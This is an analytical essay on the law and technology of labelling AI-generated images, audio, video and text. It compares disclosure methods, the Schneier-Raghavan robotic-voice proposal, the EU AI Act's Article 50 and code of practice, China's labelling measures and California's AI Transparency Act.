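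The exception suits the disaster film better than the Harris parody. A feature film is obviously fiction, but whether a parody is "evidently" satirical depends on who is watching. The exception also relies on context that reposting can remove. A shot that is plainly fictional in a cinema may look like news in a social media feed, and the person who reposts it may not be a professional user with a duty to label it.

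India's IT ministry initially proposed, in October 2025, that a label cover at least 10% of an AI-made image or video, or take up the first 10% of an audio recording. On a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, that would be a strip 100 pixels high along one edge. A three-minute song would open with 18 seconds of notice, and an hour-long podcast with six minutes.

The final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, dropped the 10% minimum. Visual labels must be prominent and easy to notice, audio must begin with a prominent notice, and files must also carry metadata where technically feasible. This is much more sensible for the song, which could now open with a few spoken or sung words. Without a fixed percentage, though, platforms have to guess what a regulator will consider prominent, so cautious ones may make their labels larger than necessary.

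All of these options trade damage to the work against the chance that the disclosure will survive.

| Where the notice goes | Effect on the work | If someone reposts a short clip |
|---|---|---|
| On screen throughout | Covers part of every frame | Usually survives |
| At the start | Delays the work and may spoil a surprise | Lost if the clip starts later |
| In the credits | Almost none | Usually lost |
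| On the platform's page | None | Lost |

For a parody, a sensible compromise might be a small mark that stays in one corner, with a fuller notice in the caption. Viewers with doubts could look for the mark, while others might not notice it until after the punchline. But being easy to miss would also weaken the disclosure, since people in the Canadian experiment barely responded to a small disclaimer.

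### Voices that sound robotic

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan want listeners to be able to recognize AI voices by their sound. In Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), they propose that AI companies put every synthetic voice through a ring modulator, which multiplies the sound wave by a steady low tone. A 30-hertz tone, for example, turns the part of a voice at 200 hertz into parts at 170 and 230 hertz. The effect is familiar from the Daleks, the villains of the television series *Doctor Who*.

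Schneier and Raghavan suggest a standard tone between 30 and 80 hertz and an effect strength of at least 20%. The effect would work in any language and in a one-second clip. Unlike a spoken notice, it would also reach someone who joins a call or recording halfway through.

Some readers of Schneier's blog said the samples sounded like a bad phone line, not a robot, in which case listeners wouldn't learn anything from the effect. Others found the effect grating, and one with poor hearing could barely understand the strongest sample. Several preferred a bot that introduces itself as one, or a law against AI lying when asked whether it's human.

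The effect would also be easy to remove. At a 20% mix, it multiplies the voice by a number that moves between 0.6 and 1, 30 times a second. Software that works out the timing can divide by the same numbers and largely restore the original. Forging the effect is even easier because it works on human voices, as it did with the actors who voiced the Daleks. Someone could add it to a recording of a politician's genuine admission and then dismiss the recording as AI.

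Schneier and Raghavan accept that scammers won't cooperate, and expect the main benefit to come from major companies' popular voice services. But if nearly all legitimate AI voices sounded robotic, a cloned voice without the effect might be more convincing, much as an unlabelled picture can seem more authentic. One reader similarly argued that the rule would leave people more exposed to criminals. The proposal makes most sense for customer service calls. The effect would ruin a song or an audiobook, and imposing it on someone who needs a synthetic voice to speak would be cruel.

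### Hidden marks are compelled too

Watermarks and metadata leave the joke, the film shot and the song unchanged for the audience, but requiring them can still raise the constitutional problem. Mendez, quoting an earlier appeals court decision, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), wrote that even a "pure 'transparency' measure" faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. A law that made Kohls write "AI voice" in a file's metadata would still make him state something, though it would probably have a better chance in court than AB 2839 had, because metadata can't drown out a message.

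Lawmakers can instead make the company behind the AI tool add the mark. The satirist then doesn't have to do anything, and the government can argue that it is regulating a product. But a platform that finds the mark can display its own notice beside the parody, in words that the satirist didn't choose and can't always remove. That notice might hurt the joke almost as much as a burned-in label would.

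A hidden mark can also expose the speaker, as with the filmmaker whose editing software put her name in a signed record. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected anonymous political speech by striking down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Requiring a record that names the person who made a political video would be hard to reconcile with that decision. A mark that identifies only the AI tool is much safer and still discloses AI use.

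In an August 2026 article on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page, Masnick argues that the EU's marking rules will burden legitimate users the most. This is plausible, since people with something to hide can choose a tool that adds no mark. Still, an anonymous watermark burdens a satirist far less than a disclaimer covering most of the screen, but viewers who mistake the parody for a real speech depend on someone else to check for the watermark.

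## Laws that require several channels at once

The European Union, China and California all require AI companies to add machine-readable marks, but they differ on who must give people a visible notice and whether platforms must look for the marks.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI companies must add | Machine-readable marks | Metadata, plus a visible label on content that could mislead people | A hidden disclosure, and the option of a visible one |
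| What the person who posts must do | Label deepfakes and some text, if acting professionally | Declare AI content to the platform | Nothing |
| What platforms must do | The largest must reduce serious risks, and labels are one option | Check the metadata and display a label | From 2027, read standard provenance data and show it to users |
| Must AI companies offer a detector? | Yes | No | Yes, free of charge |
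| Does the law cover text? | Yes | Yes | No |

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides disclosure duties between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must mark their systems' images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Deployers must disclose deepfakes in a way people can see or hear. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

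The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these duties. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The AI Act's definition of a deepfake refers to "existing" people, places and events, but the Commission reads this to include anything that could plausibly exist. The picture of the flooded street therefore counts even if the street doesn't exist, while a picture of an elephant driving a car doesn't.

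The exception for reviewed text is fairly strict. A weather service that posts an AI-generated storm warning has to label it unless someone with relevant knowledge has checked the facts. Correcting the grammar isn't enough, and if AI rewrites the warning after the check, the exception no longer applies.

Deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden marks. If a news site publishes the flooded street, the site needs to add a visible label even when the file has both a watermark and a signed record.

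These duties began on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July that would enter into force three days later. It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add marks and detectors. Deployers got no extra time, but nobody has to label deepfakes made before August.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

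### The code of practice

Article 50 doesn't specify which marks to use. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* dates its adoption to 9 July. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission warns that companies that don't sign will have to show that their own methods are adequate, and that different national authorities will judge those methods case by case.

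For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, the code requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. It doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC observes that only C2PA meets the code's criteria. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text needs no mark. Fingerprints and logs are optional. A provider can use a single technique instead if it can prove that it works at least as well.

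The case for two layers is that they fail in different ways. If a signed record survives 30% of reposts and a watermark independently survives 80%, at least one survives 86% of the time. The record adds only six percentage points to the survival rate, so its main value is that it holds more detail and anyone can read it.

Under the code, marks should withstand screenshots, printing and scanning, paraphrasing and deliberate attacks, but only as far as technically feasible. Until common benchmarks exist, providers largely set their own tests, though authorities can review the results.

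Signatories must also offer free detectors. They can limit text detectors to verified experts such as journalists and researchers, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Anyone who checks a file can ask for a signed copy of the result, which would help a fact-checker prove later what the detector found.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. One permitted method is a public "signpost" in the content that shows which company's detector to use, so a fact-checker could run one detector instead of ten.

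The code favours in-band disclosure for visible labels. A deployer should embed the label in the picture or video, with the letters "AI" as its main element. In a video, the label should appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people may join late or share a clip. Audio should open with a short spoken notice. The code also accepts an overlay that is shown over the content but not embedded in it, so a viewer who downloads the picture may not get the label.

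The EU offers free icons reading "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED", as the March draft proposed, and a third reading only "AI". In user tests across several member states, people noticed every design but found those with a word such as "modified" clearer. According to the code, the full findings were to follow. The tests covered noticing, understanding and trust, so they don't show how the icons affect belief in a false claim.

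### When nobody has to tell the viewer

The person who posted the flooded street in the original example may have no duty to label it. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the European Commission confirms that this includes individuals who make deepfakes and post them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional and must label them.

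The AI Act requires the company behind an image generator to mark the images it produces, but doesn't require platforms to read or keep the marks. This is because a platform that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but can't fine them under the AI Act if they don't.

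A different law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health. Article 35(1)(k) lists "prominent markings" on realistic fakes among the measures they can take. It is broader than the AI Act in that it also covers fakes made with ordinary editing software.

A platform can choose measures other than labelling if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective. *Drowning in AI Slop* calls labelling a clear expectation but not a direct legal obligation. Commission guidance from 2024 recommends that large platforms label deepfakes that could affect elections and keep the labels on when people reshare the deepfakes. Neither the law nor the published guidance specifies what a label should look like or how platforms should handle mistakes.

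The AI Act therefore binds those who generate the content, while the Digital Services Act only calls for labels from the largest platforms that spread it. If a private individual posts the flooded street, nobody has a definite legal duty to tell viewers that AI made it. The platform probably doesn't have to remove the post for lacking a label either, according to legal scholars cited in *Drowning in AI Slop*.

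The exemption for individuals has a reasonable purpose, since a duty on every private user would be hard to enforce and would burden people who share harmless jokes. But it makes the platform's role much more important, and the EU's rules are least definite about that role.

### China makes platforms read the marks

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI companies to put an implicit label in the file's metadata, including the company's name or code and a reference number for the content. If a company's service could confuse the public, for example by cloning voices or generating realistic scenes, the company must also add an explicit label that people can see or hear. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

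A companion national standard requires lettering on a picture to be at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side, which is 50 pixels on a 1,000-by-1,000 picture. For audio, the standard allows "AI" in Morse code, which takes less time than a spoken sentence but helps only listeners who recognise it.

Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must then check the file and choose one of three notices:

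- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-made, the notice states this as a fact.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares AI use, the content may be AI-made.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds an explicit label or other traces of AI, the content is suspected to be AI-made.

The different notices tell viewers how strong the evidence is, a sensible feature that European and Californian law lack. A screenshot of the flooded street would lack the original's metadata, but the platform could still give it the third notice if it found other evidence. The platform must also write its own label into the file's metadata, which could help the next platform that receives the file.

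One drawback of these requirements is reduced privacy. A user can ask an AI company for a copy without the explicit label, but the company must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep records of the request for at least six months. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission's guidelines state that providers should not process information about the content's creator in order to mark the content.

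### California starts with the AI company

California's AI Transparency Act, as it took effect in August 2026, applies to AI companies whose systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a latent disclosure in images, video and audio, containing the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also give the public a free detector and give users the option of adding a manifest disclosure. Senator Becker's bill would remove the duty to offer that option.

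A 2025 amendment added duties for platforms with more than two million monthly users, starting on 1 January 2027. They must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users it is there and let them inspect it. They also must not knowingly strip it, as far as technically feasible.

This goes further than the EU's rules, but it depends on the file arriving with its provenance data intact. The platform duty covers provenance data in standard formats, so a watermark that only its own company's detector can find may not trigger a notice. A screenshot of the flooded street could reach viewers without a notice.

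### The argument for layering

All three systems combine channels because no single one does everything. The Commission's own technical study, quoted by Bertuzzi, in *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?*, concluded that "a combination of solutions is more powerful than any single measure". As an argument for requiring hidden marks as well as visible labels, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

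1. People need to know about AI use when they first see the content.
2. Only a visible or audible sign can tell them at that moment.
3. Such signs are easy to lose, or burden the work and its author.
4. Invisible marks last longer.
5. Platforms will find the invisible marks and turn them into visible notices.

The first premise has fairly good support. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a warning beforehand removed a little over 60% of a fake confession's influence, so an early notice is valuable but not a complete remedy.

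The second is nearly true by definition, since nobody scrolling through a feed runs a detector on every post. But people don't always notice a visible sign. Canadians rated a small disclaimer about the same as no label, and Instagram put about 40% of its AI labels behind a click.

Good evidence also supports the third premise, including corner labels that were cropped out and parodies that a label would ruin. However, a burned-in label often outlasts metadata.

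The fourth premise is true of only some marks. It fits image watermarks much better than it fits metadata or text watermarks after a thorough paraphrase.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Even in the September 2026 upload test, platforms labelled only 74% of the uploads that had a readable signed record, and coverage in ordinary feeds was much lower. If 90% of AI pictures leave the generator with a signed record, 60% of those still have it when they reach a platform, and the platform labels 74% of the ones that do, only about 40% of all the pictures get a label.

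The fourth and fifth premises also tend to hold for different marks. Watermarks are the most likely to last, but none of the four platforms in that test listed watermark detection among its methods. A law can require both kinds of mark and still leave viewers uninformed, because the mark that reaches the platform may not be the one the platform checks for.

Platforms that earn money from engagement may also be slow to disclose AI involvement voluntarily. Uuk summarises a Politico report in which Ashley Casovan, of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, expects people to go from guessing whether AI was involved to seeing a verified symbol. Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher at Cambridge, replies in effect that AI companies can't bring this about without the platforms, and adds that engagement drops once people know something is AI-made.

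Chinese law requires what the fifth premise assumes, and California law will require it for standard provenance data. The EU still relies on guidance, encouragement and the platforms' own interest in avoiding trouble under the Digital Services Act.

### Marks that no person ever sees

Article 50(5) requires clear information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure", which an ordinary reader would take to mean when someone first sees a picture. This appears to answer the possible objection that a provider can obey Article 50 without informing anybody.

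For providers' marks, the European Commission interprets "first exposure" differently, as the moment when people are "willing to verify the origin of a specific piece of content" and open the detector. Someone who sees the picture of the flooded street, believes it and scrolls on has therefore not reached first exposure, and the provider has done everything required even though the viewer is still wrong about the picture.

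This reading stretches the wording, but it's hard to see another that would work. A provider can't know where a picture will appear, so to inform every viewer directly it would have to put a visible label on every output, including retouched family photographs and scenes for films. The Commission still applies the ordinary meaning to deployers, who know what they are publishing and roughly who will see it.

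Defenders of hidden marks also argue more broadly that a platform can't tell anyone about a mark until software can read it. Without marks, platforms would have to rely on users' declarations and on classifiers that can wrongly flag real photographs as AI-generated. The Commission similarly notes that providers' marks can help large platforms detect and label AI content.

That reply justifies requiring marks, but not requiring marks alone. A machine-readable mark makes a notice possible, but somebody still has to read the mark and display the notice. The objection is therefore weak against China's system, which requires platforms to do both. It is stronger against the EU's, at least for private users' posts, where the law requires a detector but doesn't require anyone to use it and display a notice.

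Some of the remaining gap would close if platforms used the detectors themselves. The code encourages AI companies to help build detection into platforms. The interoperability deadline in February should make this easier, although technical access only gives platforms the ability to check.

### Early compliance

About 190 organisations had signed the EU's code by the end of July 2026. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had all signed the provider section, so it covers many of the most widely used systems. xAI, Midjourney and Luma were not on the list. They must still comply with Article 50, but have to demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

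The deployers on the list include advertising agencies, Lithuanian and Greek news sites, Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. They were never the most likely sources of deceptive deepfakes. Their signatures may help make the icons familiar, but they won't do much to expose a fake whose author wants to stay hidden.

The September upload test took place seven weeks after the rules began, and only Luma's two files had no machine-readable mark. Luma may not have breached the rules, because providers of older systems had until December to comply. The test used popular tools, so it may overstate how common marks are among smaller ones.

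The law is probably also a major reason for the timing of Anthropic's and OpenAI's text watermarks, since most such efforts were voluntary before August. Meta's declaration rule for photorealistic images began on 2 December, the day the transition ended. That may be a coincidence, since the AI Act didn't require the rule.

Enforcement has had much less time to show results. National market surveillance authorities handle most cases, and the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. Authorities have been able to act against deployers since August, but they could not act against providers of older systems for missing marks until this month.

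Foreign deepfakes will be harder to police. Bertuzzi points out that a deepfake made outside Europe can reach millions of Europeans within minutes. The AI Act applies to professionals abroad who foresee that people in the EU will see their deepfakes, but an authority has to find the person behind an anonymous account before it can fine them.

In California, each violation of the AI Transparency Act can cost a company $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. The EU's maximum fine is a much stronger deterrent, but it applies to the companies that make the marks and the professionals who publish deepfakes, not to a platform that ignores a mark on someone else's post.
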